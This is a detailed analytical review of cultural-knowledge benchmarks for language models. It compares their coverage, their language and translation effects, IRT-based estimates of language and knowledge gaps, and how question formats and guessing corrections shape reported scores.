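CultureBank's coverage depends on who writes in English on TikTok and Reddit. The comments that Shi and colleagues collected date from May 2019 to August 2023, and India blocked TikTok in June 2020. For most of that period, people in India could not easily join TikTok discussions about India, but tourists and Indians abroad could.

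### What people choose to write about

CulturalBench has no quota for topics, and the topics its writers chose vary by country. In the current version, 14 of the 36 questions about Italy (38.9%) are about food, and 10 of the 42 about Israel (23.8%) are about religion. Chiu and colleagues see this as a strength because it shows what people themselves consider important. Their view has some merit, since it would be odd if the Italian set had no more questions about food than the other sets.

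CulturalBench asked its question writers what makes their culture so different from mainstream culture in the United States and suggested looking for things that would surprise Americans, such as taking off one's shoes indoors in Japan or celebrating a girl's 15th birthday in Mexico. It also suggested misleading the model with wrong options that would be correct in the United States. Like CultureBank, CulturalBench therefore somewhat favors what is surprising, in this case to Americans. A custom that Peruvians and Americans share is unlikely to be included, however important it is in Peru.

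The choice of topics also affects the scores. In BLEnD, Myung and colleagues found that models did worse on questions about food and holidays than on those about work and education. If this holds for CulturalBench, the scores will understate how familiar models are with a country whose annotators wrote many questions about food.

BLEnD seems to avoid this problem in its short-answer part, where all 16 places get the same 500 questions, 105 of them about food. Its multiple-choice part is much less balanced. It repeats questions with different wrong options, and the number of versions varies by place. Of the 3,699 multiple-choice questions about Iran, 2,135 (58%) are about holidays and leisure. For Greece, 1,345 of 2,734 (49%) are about food. Comparing a model's simple average scores for the two places would largely compare its knowledge of Iranian holidays and leisure with its knowledge of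 Greek food. Averaging within each topic first could correct this.

### Four measures of coverage

Papers usually emphasize the number of countries they cover, but at least three other measures are useful. The table also shows the number of items per place, the share of the world's population covered, and the attention to diversity within a country. The population shares are rough calculations from UN estimates for 2024.

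| | CVQA | CulturalBench | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 30 countries in 39 country-language pairs | 45 countries and regions | 16 countries and regions |
| Items per place | At least 200 per pair | 17 to 59 | 500 short-answer questions; 1,899 to 3,699 multiple-choice items |
| Share of world population | About 62% | About 75% | About 35% |
| Diversity within a country | Six languages for India, four for Indonesia, two for Ethiopia | Extra panels for groups in the UK and the US | Separate sets for Assam, West Java and Northern Nigeria |

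CulturalBench covers the most places and the largest population but has by far the fewest items per place, and a score based on 17 or even 59 questions is imprecise. BLEnD has the most items and the fewest places. CVQA is in between and shows the most variety within large countries.

CultureBank does not fit into the table. Shi and colleagues list 730 cultural groups for TikTok, with an average of only 16 descriptors per group (11,754 in total). For Reddit the average is six. The test portion averages fewer than two descriptors per TikTok group, too few to score most of them. Population shares also make little sense here because the groups overlap.

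The population figures also depend on whether they count whole countries or only the regions covered. The 62% for CVQA includes all of France, although the dataset covers France only through Breton, which few French people speak. The 35% for BLEnD counts only the people of Assam and Northern Nigeria. Counting all of India and Nigeria instead would raise that figure to over 50% without adding any questions.

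The number of questions also isn't proportional to population. CulturalBench, by Chiu and colleagues, has 46 questions about India and 36 about Hong Kong, or one for every 32 million people in India and one for every 200,000 in Hong Kong. Equal numbers are reasonable for comparing places, since each place's score then has about the same precision, but an average over them is a poor measure of how well a model serves the world's people.

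CVQA's average has a different bias, because India accounts for six of the 39 pairs and Indonesia for four. Doing well on these two countries therefore raises a model's overall score more than doing equally well on Kenya and Norway. Averaging by country first would reduce India's weight from 15% to 3%, which seems too low for a country with more than a sixth of the world's population. No weighting is neutral, so anyone who reports an average should explain the weights.

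Some regions are missing altogether:

- **CVQA** has nothing from the United States, Canada, Oceania, southern Africa or mainland Southeast Asia. Egypt is its only Arab country.
- **CulturalBench** has nothing from East or Central Africa, and its African questions come from five countries: Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population and 12% of the questions.
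- **BLEnD** has nothing from South America, Oceania or southern Africa. Assam is its only set from South Asia, a region with about a quarter of the world's people.

Central Asia is absent from all three.

### Nigeria in each dataset

The main datasets all arguably cover Nigeria, but each represents the country differently. Nigeria has over 230 million people and hundreds of languages. Its largest groups are the Hausa in the north, the Yoruba in the southwest and the Igbo in the southeast.

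| Dataset | What stands for Nigeria | Questions | Language of the questions | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | Igbo speakers | At least 200 | Igbo and English | A team of at most three |
| CulturalBench | The whole country | 34 | English | Nigerians on Prolific |
| BLEnD | Northern Nigeria | 500 short-answer, 2,008 multiple-choice | Hausa and English; multiple choice in English only | Five people recruited directly |

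CVQA covers Nigeria from the perspective of the southeast. One of the examples that Romero and colleagues gave their annotators shows a traditional Igbo marriage and asks where people hold this ceremony. The accepted answer is the home of the bride's father. A Hausa speaker from Kano, in the north, might get this wrong, so a model's wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks knowledge of Kano's culture.

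Nigeria is the only West African country in CulturalBench. The "West Africa" results that Chiu and colleagues report are therefore based on 34 questions about Nigeria and don't cover Ghana or Senegal. The demographic percentages for West African annotators are consistent with 62 entries, 40 of them from men and all but four from people under 40. These annotators' votes decided whether questions, such as the one about the Yoruba greeting for elders, stayed in the benchmark.

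BLEnD covers only the north, and even there people often disagreed. On average, the most popular answer got 2.78 votes out of five, the lowest of all 16 places. When asked which holiday brings families together, four annotators named Eid and three named Christmas, so at least two must have given both. Myung and colleagues could record this because they let people give several answers. If they had accepted only one answer, the dataset would have left out the holiday of either the region's Muslims or its Christians.

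CultureBank may also cover Nigerians, through English comments about them. The commenters could be Nigerians in Lagos, Nigerians in London or visitors from elsewhere, and the descriptors do not distinguish these groups.

The scores for Nigeria are also inconsistent. On the stricter version of CulturalBench, GPT-4o got 25 of the 34 Nigerian questions right (73.5%), which made West Africa its best of 14 regions. On CulturalVQA, the 2024 picture dataset with open answers, GPT-4o did worst on Nigeria, with 43%. The annotators are only part of the explanation, because the two tests also differ in format and one uses pictures. Chance also contributes to the difference. Chiu and colleagues gave the same 34 questions to OpenAI's o1, which had the best overall score on CulturalBench, and it got only 18 right.

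No single result here is enough to judge how well models answer questions about Nigeria. A useful dataset for the country would need three things that none of the main datasets combines: questions from at least the three largest groups, separate scores for each group, and enough annotators to distinguish regional customs from personal habits.

### Breadth or local authors

BLEnD collected five answers to each of 500 questions, with 30 questions per person, which takes about 83 people per country. Covering the 188 countries and regions of CultureVLM this way would take more than 15,000 people, many of them in places where recruitment platforms have almost no users. The broadest datasets therefore rely on existing documents and language models.

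GIMMICK covers 144 countries, many more than any of the main datasets, with 728 cultural events and practices. That is about five per country, which gives a very thin picture of each, and practices famous enough to be well documented do not necessarily shape daily life. CultureVLM has far more material, but a language model wrote part of it. CultureScope, from 2025, goes further and uses a scheme of 140 cultural dimensions to generate questions automatically for any chosen culture.

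Automatic question writing works less well for less documented places. A language model can write good questions about Italy because its training text covers the country extensively. For a country with little coverage, it will tend to write questions about the few facts in that text, and another model trained on similar text will probably answer them correctly. Scores could then be too high for the places where a test would be most useful. Local checkers can remove false statements, but they cannot easily see which topics the questions leave out.

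Datasets with local authors are usually narrower. Afri-MCQA has about 7,500 questions in 15 African languages, all written by native speakers. It includes Hausa, whereas CVQA's only Nigerian language is Igbo. PUMA covers only Poland. Both can go into more detail than a global dataset has room for. But comparing a model's scores on the two can't show whether it knows Poland better than Kenya, because different people wrote the questions to different standards.

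Global PIQA, a 2025 test of practical common sense, suggests that a dataset can have both broad coverage and human authors. For this dataset, 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote questions by hand in 116 language varieties. More than half of the questions written separately for each language mention local foods, customs or other cultural details. Like CVQA, Global PIQA relied on researchers as contributors, so its question writers come from a small and highly educated part of each society.

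OpenAI's IndQA, also from 2025, covers only India. Its 2,278 questions in 12 languages were written by 261 experts in fields such as literature, food and history. Each expert wrote about nine questions on average, far fewer than each annotator wrote for CVQA, and the dataset includes twice as many languages for India as CVQA does. The experts are insiders by any of the four tests above, but they are also specialists. A scholar of Tamil literature can easily write a question that most Tamil speakers could not answer. A model that fails it may still know what people in Chennai eat for breakfast, which is closer to what BLEnD tests.

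## Knowledge of a culture and knowledge of its language

A model may answer a Tamil question about breakfast in Chennai incorrectly because it does not know what people there eat, or because it does not understand Tamil well enough to follow the question. A single accuracy figure combines errors caused by a lack of cultural knowledge with errors caused by a lack of language proficiency.

A low score on a cultural test in Tamil can reflect weak Tamil or limited knowledge of Tamil Nadu's customs, and the score alone doesn't show which. Suppose one model has the cultural knowledge to answer 80% of the questions but the language ability to process only 60% of them, while another has the knowledge for 50% and the language ability for 96%. If the two abilities are independent and neither model guesses, both score 48%. BLEnD's low scores for Ethiopia, based on questions in Amharic, are ambiguous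 in the same way.

### English, the local language or both

CVQA has every question in both English and the local language, so a model's scores in the two can be compared. In 2024, GPT-4o scored almost the same in both, whereas LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 14 points lower in the local languages. Some of the low scores barely measure cultural knowledge. For Mongolia, Romero and colleagues report that LLaVA scored 40% in English and 27.6% in Mongolian. Random guessing would give 25%, so the Mongolian score mainly shows that the model can't read Mongolian. The model evidently knows a little about Mongolia, since it scored 40% in English.

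The language also changes which topics look difficult. In English, LLaVA scored highest on people and everyday life. In the local languages, its score in that category fell by 21 points, and it scored highest on vehicles. Its scores on pop culture, geography and vehicles fell by only eight or nine points. One possible reason is that many answers in these categories are names, which look similar in many languages.

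BLEnD tests models on short-answer questions in both English and the local language, but its multiple-choice questions are only in English. On the short-answer questions, models did better in the local language for places with widely used languages, such as Spain and China, but better in English for places whose languages have little training data, such as Azerbaijan, West Java and Ethiopia. Myung and colleagues conclude that the local language helps once a model is proficient enough in it. The scoring may also favour the local language, because annotators wrote their answers in it and translated them afterwards. For example, the name of a Greek dish usually has one spelling in Greek but may have several in English, so a correct English answer may not match the translation.

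A single answer can be hard to classify. When people reviewed GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea, they marked 18% as unnatural because the model had used words that only South Koreans use, which is a mistake about the language and arguably also about the culture.

CulturalBench and CultureBank use only English, in CultureBank's case because its source comments were in English. Chiu and colleagues argue that using English in CulturalBench makes regions easier to compare. If the questions about Bangladesh were in Bengali, a low score could simply mean that the model had been trained on little Bengali. This is a good reason to measure knowledge in English, but the score then shows how well a model answers questions about Bangladesh in English, and a Bangladeshi who asks in Bengali may get much worse answers.

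Chiu and colleagues also tested whether models answer better in the local language than in English. Three native speakers translated the 149 questions about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. On the stricter version of the benchmark, GPT-4o scored 62.4% in English and 57.0% in Chinese, a difference of eight questions. This difference may be due to chance, depending on how many answers changed in total. For example, if 14 went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, also scored slightly lower in Chinese, and both models scored lower in Chinese on the multiple-choice version too.

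These results give no sign that English-only testing underestimates the two models. But Chinese is one of the languages that models handle best, so the test can't show whether the same is true for Bengali or Nepali.

Results from a newer dataset suggest the opposite. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 regions, which annotators wrote or revised in the main language of each region. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored about eight points lower on the same questions in English. This may be partly because the annotators left the place unstated when they could, so translating a question into English removed a clue to the country. Searching in the local language may also find more useful pages.

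| Dataset | Model | Questions written in | English (%) | Local language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Local language | 49.6 | 35.5 |
| CVQA | InstructBLIP | Local language | 49.0 | 31.9 |
| CVQA | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Local language | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| CVQA | GPT-4o | Local language | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| CulturalBench, strict version, Chinese questions | GPT-4o | English | 62.4 | 57.0 |
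| CulturalBench, strict version, Chinese questions | Qwen 2.5 72B | English | 55.7 | 52.3 |
| CulturALL | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | Local language | 36.4 | 44.5 |

In CulturalBench and CulturALL, models did better in the language the questions were originally written in. On CVQA, the results for the two strong models were too close to show a clear difference between languages. Weak models such as InstructBLIP, which supports only English, did much better in English whatever the original language was.

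### Separating the two abilities

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, measure language proficiency separately with a second set of questions that are culture-agnostic, meaning they require no knowledge of a particular culture. If a model can answer a chemistry question in English but not in Telugu, it probably knows the chemistry but doesn't know enough Telugu. Its losses on such questions estimate the language penalty, which one can compare with its losses on culture-specific questions.

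Subtracting percentages would be misleading because the two sets differ in difficulty and the same gain in percentage points can remove different shares of a model's mistakes. Improving from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them, while improving from 90% to 95% removes half.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on one scale. They chose the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model:

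P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if the two are equal, 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit below. On this scale, going from 50% to 55% is a gain of 0.20 units, and going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75.

Each question has the same difficulty in both languages, but each model has a separate ability for every combination of language and question type. The formula implies that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is θ − b. When one compares the same question in two languages, b cancels out and only the difference in ability remains. The study defines three such differences:

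- **Global gap:** ability in the local language minus ability in English, on culture-agnostic questions. It measures the language penalty.
- **Local gap:** the same difference on culture-specific questions. It combines the language penalty with any advantage of asking about a culture in its own language.
- **Knowledge gap:** the local gap minus the global gap. It is meant to isolate that advantage.

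For Telugu and Nepali, the average global gap is −1.22 and the average local gap is −0.27, so the knowledge gap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in Telugu or Nepali would fall to 23% for a culture-agnostic question but only to 43% for a culture-specific one. The language penalty alone would have reduced both to 23%.

People can get worse answers in their own language even when the knowledge gap is positive. In this example, someone asking about Nepali customs would do better in English. Zhang and colleagues call the advantage "masked" because the model's poor Nepali more than cancels it out.

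### Results for 13 languages

The study covers 79 models. The 2,058 culture-agnostic questions come from Global-MMLU, a translated and annotated version of the English test MMLU. The culture-specific questions come mostly from local exams and similar sources, ranging from 73 questions for Japanese to 1,000 each for Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these into English. Native speakers rated every translation and judged whether the question needed local knowledge. The researchers kept only the questions that needed it and were translated well. Unlike in CulturALL, the prompt named the country in both languages.

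| Languages, from least to most training data | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

On culture-agnostic questions, models did better in English than in any other language tested, even French (−0.37) and Chinese (−0.44). On culture-specific questions, the result depended on the language and the model. However, the knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations.

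The four closed models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest language penalties. For most languages, their uncorrected scores on culture-specific questions were higher in the local language than in English. English-only tests may therefore miss more of the newest models' cultural knowledge than they did with models in 2024.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five models with extra training in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five did better on culture-specific questions in the local language than in English, but still did worse on culture-agnostic ones. The knowledge gap was larger than in general models for the Greek and Polish models, but slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. The extra training seems to have improved the models' command of the language more reliably than their access to cultural knowledge.

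### Does translation leave difficulty unchanged?

The method assumes that a question is equally difficult in both languages. This assumption is especially important here because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions, and translation losses in either set increase the knowledge gap. The culture-agnostic questions started in English, so any loss lowers the local-language scores and makes the global gap more negative. The culture-specific questions started in the local language, so any loss lowers the English scores and makes the local gap more positive.

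The average knowledge gap across the 13 languages is about 0.75. If translation made every question harder by 0.38 units, the two errors would add up to the whole gap. A loss of that size would reduce a 50% chance of a correct answer to 41%. This seems large for translations that native speakers have approved, but even half of it would account for half the gap. The native speakers in this study checked only the translations into English, not those from Global-MMLU. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* that on average 31.8% of the Global-MMLU questions they tested changed significantly in difficulty relative to English, though they used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

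Even a perfect translation would not remove the problem entirely, because models may have seen the original questions in training. MMLU has been online in English for years, and many local exams are online in the local language. A model that remembers the wording of a Greek exam question would do better in Greek even if Greek gave it no easier access to Greek culture in general, and this too would increase the knowledge gap. A useful check would be to translate questions on subjects such as physics from the same Greek exams into English. If models also did unusually well on the Greek versions of those questions, the original wording would be a better explanation than culture.

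The one-parameter model also assumes that all questions separate strong from weak models equally sharply. If the culture-agnostic questions separated them twice as sharply, the same language penalty would look twice as large on those questions. The −1.22 for Telugu and Nepali would then correspond to −0.61 on the culture-specific questions, and the knowledge gap would shrink from 0.95 to 0.34. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of their model, which differ in how they score the answers and fit the data, but all four make this assumption.

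For some questions, equal difficulty may not be possible. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue that certain expressions, such as honorifics, have no faithful translation into languages that don't make the same distinctions. One of their examples is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's hard work. Depending on the situation, it can also express the speakers' relative rank or a sense of obligation, most of which is lost in the translation "good job". The argument is mainly theoretical, and it probably matters less for exam questions about history or law than for questions about etiquette.

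These objections make the size of the knowledge gap uncertain, and they could fully explain some of the smaller gaps. The effects they describe would need to be quite large to explain all the gaps. The local language probably helps models recall local knowledge, but less than the published figures suggest.

### Do models do better on their developers' home region?

Zhang and colleagues found that models gain more from the local language when their developers come from the region. On culture-specific questions, Chinese models had an average local gap of +1.07 for Chinese, against +0.28 for other models. The knowledge gap was also larger for Chinese models in Chinese (1.44 against 0.74), models from the United Arab Emirates in Arabic (1.25 against 0.65) and French models in French (1.05 against 0.75). The knowledge gap was no larger for two models built for European languages in general. These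 groups included only six Chinese models, three French models and two from the Emirates.

Chiu and colleagues found that models had no advantage on CulturalBench questions about the region where they were developed. On the current version's questions about East Asia, the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek V3 scored 58.8% and 61.3%, while GPT-4o scored 64.6%. On questions about Western Europe, the French model Mistral Large scored 44.6% and GPT-4o scored 56.2%.

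The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues compare a model's performance in two languages, while Chiu and colleagues compare different models in one language. For example, a Chinese model might score 50% on questions about China in English and 74% in Chinese, while an American model scores 75% and 80%. The Chinese model would gain much more from the switch to Chinese but still be behind. Its deficit would be 25 points in English and only six in Chinese, so an English-only test could hide most of the Chinese model's strength.

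The translated CulturalBench questions are a small test of this explanation, and they don't clearly support it. On the strict version, Qwen scored 6.7 points below GPT-4o in English and 4.7 points below it in Chinese. On the multiple-choice version, the gap was 4.7 points in English and 8.0 in Chinese. With 149 questions, neither change means much, but if English were the main reason for Qwen's lower scores, we would expect the gap to be noticeably smaller in Chinese.

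BLEnD gives the explanation more support, because an earlier Qwen model came first on its Chinese-language questions about China. HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, also did better than GPT-4 on North Korea when the questions were in Korean. The type of question may also matter. The Chinese questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues come from CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart to MMLU, and Chinese developers may train their models on a lot of similar exam material. CulturalBench's questions are mostly about daily life and were first written in English. English-only testing therefore probably explains part of the difference in findings, but the evidence is too thin to say how much.

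### Can a translated test replace a local one?

Developers often report scores on translated versions of MMLU as evidence that a model works well in a language. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested how well such scores predict results on tests that people wrote in the language itself. They gave 29 models translated MMLU questions and seven local tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian.

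They first compared the models' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For Skolprov, a set of questions from Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, τ was 0.89. Ignoring ties, the two tests put about 94% of model pairs in the same order. For SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events, τ was only 0.51, which corresponds to about 75% of pairs.

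A high τ is not enough, because a strong model tends to do well on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each local score from the model's size and its result on Belebele, a reading comprehension test in the same language. They then added the translated MMLU score and measured how much more of the variation in local scores this explained. Like the culture-agnostic questions in *The Masked Advantage*, Belebele separately measures how well a model handles the language.

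| Local test | Language | Kendall's τ | Additional variation explained (points) | Evidence that the translated score helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | 0.89 | 12.8 | Robust |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6 | Robust |
| NRK quiz | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4.1 | Robust |
| School exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 2.4 | Robust |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9 | Marginal |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 0.9 | Marginal |
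| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 0.51 | 3.5 | None |

Translated MMLU was most useful for Skolprov, where only about 14% of the questions need local knowledge. It added almost nothing for the Danish citizenship and residence tests, where about 95% do. The Danish result shows why the second step was necessary, since a τ of 0.82 looks reassuring on its own. The gain was also small for the Estonian exams, but there the reason was that size and reading comprehension already explained 95% of the variation.

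The share of local content doesn't fully explain the results, because translated MMLU helped predict scores on the Norwegian quiz, which comes from the public broadcaster NRK and has many questions about Norwegian culture. The results also cover only five northern European languages and one translation system, DeepL.

SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven tests in which models write their own answers, so its weak link with MMLU could come from that format as well as from its Swedish content. A multiple-choice version of the same questions would help separate the two effects.

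## How the form of the answer changes the score

CulturalBench presents the same 1,696 questions in two formats, Easy and Hard, which makes it possible to measure how much the format affects the score. OpenAI's o1, the best model on both, scored 89.6% on Easy and 61.4% on Hard.

CulturalBench has a multiple-choice version, Easy, and a stricter version, Hard, which shows a model the four options one at a time and gives credit only if the model correctly judges all four as true or false. Chiu and colleagues tested 29 models on both versions, and every model scored at least 19 points lower on Hard.

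### Correcting for guesses

The chance level, which is the score that random guessing would reach, is 25% on Easy. On Hard it is 6.25%, because someone who tosses a coin for each of the four options gets them all right with probability 0.5⁴. The usual correction is:

corrected score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance level, and solving for *k* gives the formula. o1's corrected scores are 86% on Easy and 59% on Hard. The gap is still 27 points, so blind guessing explains almost none of it.

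The 6.25% chance baseline is also a convention, which assumes that a guesser says "true" half the time. Most questions have only one right option, and a guesser who says "true" a quarter of the time would get 10.5% of those questions right (0.25 × 0.75³). Using that figure would lower o1's corrected score on Hard by about two points.

### Four judgements for one point

The scoring rule explains more of the gap. If a model judges each option correctly with probability *p* and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right with probability *p*⁴. A score of 61.4% then requires a *p* of only 88.5%, which is close to o1's score on Easy.

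Mistakes on the same question are unlikely to be independent, however. o1 judged 90% of the options correctly if it made exactly one mistake on each question it failed, or 81% if it accepted a wrong option and rejected the right one each time. The actual percentage is unknown because the published tables give only the strict score.

The strict rule is justified because a model that always answered "false" would judge around 70% of the options correctly without knowing anything, but it would score zero on Hard.

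| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Easy, corrected (%) | Hard, corrected (%) | Accuracy per option if mistakes are independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.6 | 61.4 | 86 | 59 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.8 | 60.5 | 85 | 58 | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.3 | 38.9 | 79 | 35 | 79.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.1 | 50.1 | 73 | 47 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 73.9 | 21.2 | 65 | 16 | 67.8 |
| Aya-8B | 64.8 | 28.7 | 53 | 24 | 73.2 |

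The format also changes the ranking. DeepSeek V3 is four points ahead of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Easy and eleven points behind it on Hard. Applying the same correction to every model could not reverse their order, so the two versions must partly measure different abilities.

The ranking of regions also changes between Easy and Hard. On Easy, o1 scored slightly above its average for South America (90.5%) and lowest for Oceania. On Hard, it scored lowest for South America (51.3%) and slightly above its average for Oceania.

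A model has to pick the best option on Easy but judge each option separately on Hard. In one sample question, about what South Africans like to do to relax in both summer and winter, the options are going for a braai, hosting a backyard barbecue, heading to a beach bonfire and camping. On Easy, a model only has to pick the braai as the best fit. On Hard, it also has to reject the backyard barbecue, which is more or less what a braai is. A model that accepts both fails the question without being wrong about the custom.

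Negative questions may cause further mistakes. One asks what is *not* a common way for Moroccans to show respect to their grandparents. On Hard, a model has to decide whether "kiss their grandparents' hands" is a true answer, which is confusing even for someone who knows the custom.

Chiu and colleagues use the same human score of 92.4% for both versions, but their annotators saw all four options together. Nobody seems to have tested people on one option at a time, so the 31-point gap between people and o1 on Hard may be too large.

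### Questions with several right answers

On CulturalBench-Hard, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on questions with several. The gap was 6.1 points for people and 45.5 points for o1, which works out to roughly 65% and 20% for o1.

The scoring rule alone can produce a gap like this, because a model that tends to reject options has more chances to fail when several are right. But the rule doesn't fully explain o1's result. If o1 never accepted a wrong option and missed 35% of the right ones, it would score 65% on questions with one right answer and about 42% on those with two, which is still twice its actual score.

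Chiu and colleagues suspect that models tend to settle on one typical answer, which would plausibly explain the rest. Some questions are also awkward. One asks how people in India commonly eat their meals, and the accepted answer appears to be both "using hands/fingers" and "eating with a spoon only". On Easy, where the options are combinations of statements, this is the only combination that includes hands and leaves out chopsticks. On Hard, a model with detailed knowledge of India might reasonably reject "a spoon only".

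### Choosing without reading the question

Chiu and colleagues also tested how accurately Easy can be answered without the question. They used an embedding model, which turns texts with related meanings into similar lists of numbers, to pick the option most similar to the name of the country. This method scored 40.4%, well above the chance level of 25%.

It works because right answers often contain something people associate with the country, such as chopsticks with China. The result shows that 25% is too low an estimate of what an ignorant test-taker could score, though it does not prove that language models answer this way. If we use 40.4% as the chance level, o1's corrected score on Easy falls from 86% to 83%, while Aya-8B's falls from 53% to 41%. The usual correction, which assumes 25%, therefore benefits weak models most.

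Implausible distractors also make guessing easier. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) cites a guideline from educational testing that each wrong option should attract around 5% of test-takers, except on very easy questions. If nobody would choose two of the four options, the real chance level is 50%.

Song and Park, who study general tests, also replace the correct option with "No Answer" to test whether a model selects it when no other option fits. On CulturalBench, this would show whether a model chose the braai because it had learned the custom or because it rated the other options as less likely.

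### CVQA without its options

LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on CVQA fell from 49.6% to about 30% when the model was not shown the answer options. Romero and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to produce each of the four options, such as Jakarta or Surabaya for the city where a monument stands, and counted the most likely one as its answer, so the model still did not have to answer in free text.

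The chance level remained 25%, but LLaVA's score corrected for chance fell from 33% to 7% when the model could no longer compare the options. By this measure, it lost about four fifths of its apparent knowledge.

Part of the drop in score may come from the scoring method. The model usually assigns a long phrase a lower probability than a short one, whatever the picture shows, so it may rank a short wrong answer above a long right one. Having LLaVA write answers and local people grade them would be a better test, but much more expensive for 39 country-language pairs.

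### One fact in three forms

*BLEnD-Vis* tests the same facts with three forms of question, each with four options. For the fact linking spicy potatoes with Spain, the first form names Spain and asks for the food, the second names the food and asks for the place, and the third shows a picture of "this food" and asks for the place. Each form has 21,782 questions, built from 313 of BLEnD's question templates.

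These are average scores for 12 models:

| Place | Place named, choose the thing (%) | Thing named, choose the place (%) | Thing pictured, choose the place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| China | 61.9 | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| Ethiopia | 43.8 | 37.5 | 64.7 |
| Algeria | 50.7 | 36.8 | 53.3 |
| North Korea | 49.5 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| All 16 places | 54.0 | 52.0 | 69.8 |

Reversing the question lowered the overall average by only two points, but it raised the score for the United States by over 12 points and lowered North Korea's by 14. When models are unsure where something belongs, they probably tend to choose a well-known country. This helps whenever that country is the right answer, so the reversed question exaggerates the difference in scores between well-known and little-known places.

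The gain from pictures is more surprising, because in the third form a model has to recognise the food before it can identify where it comes from, which ought to be harder than reading its name. In CulturalBind, which pairs text and picture questions on the same fact, all the models did worse with pictures.

Pictures probably raise scores in *BLEnD-Vis* because they contain extra information. An image generator made them from prompts that included the question, the answer and the place. A picture of Spanish potatoes may show a Spanish-looking table or bar, whereas the words "spicy potatoes" could refer to food from almost anywhere. The scores by topic fit this explanation. Pictures raised the average from 44.6% to 70.7% on education, where an answer such as the name of a school subject reveals little about the place, but only from 66.0% to 71.2% on work.

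Three models averaged 74.7% on 100 facts with generated pictures and 76.3% with real photographs, so the generated pictures do not seem unusually easy. But annotators had searched for photographs that represented each fact well, and those photographs may contain the same clues to the place as the generated pictures.

GPT-4o's results also suggest that the pictures add information. It answered 63.4% of the questions correctly in the second form, 92.0% in the third and 60.8% in both. So with the picture it still answered nearly all the questions it had got right from the text alone, plus another 31% of the questions that it had got wrong. The third form's score alone would make GPT-4o look far more knowledgeable about everyday life in these places than its text-only score does.

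### Removing the picture or the question

PoVisLE, the Polish benchmark in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, has 2,366 multiple-choice, yes/no and short-answer questions about pictures. A model answers each multiple-choice question several times with the options reordered, and it has to be right every time. With four options, random guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time.

The researchers then removed either the picture or the question:

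| Model and format | Complete (%) | Without the picture (%) | Without the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 65.9 | 29.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, yes/no | 83.9 | 54.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, written answer | 64.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4, multiple choice | 62.5 | 24.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.4, yes/no | 78.7 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4, written answer | 56.6 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, multiple choice | 61.3 | 4.4 | 53.0 |
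| Claude Sonnet 5, yes/no | 80.5 | 48.3 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, written answer | 54.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The correction for guessing works well here. The complete yes/no scores look much higher than the others, but guessing alone would get 50%. After correction, Qwen scores 68% on yes/no, 66% on multiple choice and 65% on written answers. The formats contain different questions, so the close match may be partly luck.

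Without the picture, yes/no scores fell to about chance, which suggests that these questions depend on the picture. Qwen still answered 29% of the multiple-choice questions correctly every time, so some of those can be solved from the text alone.

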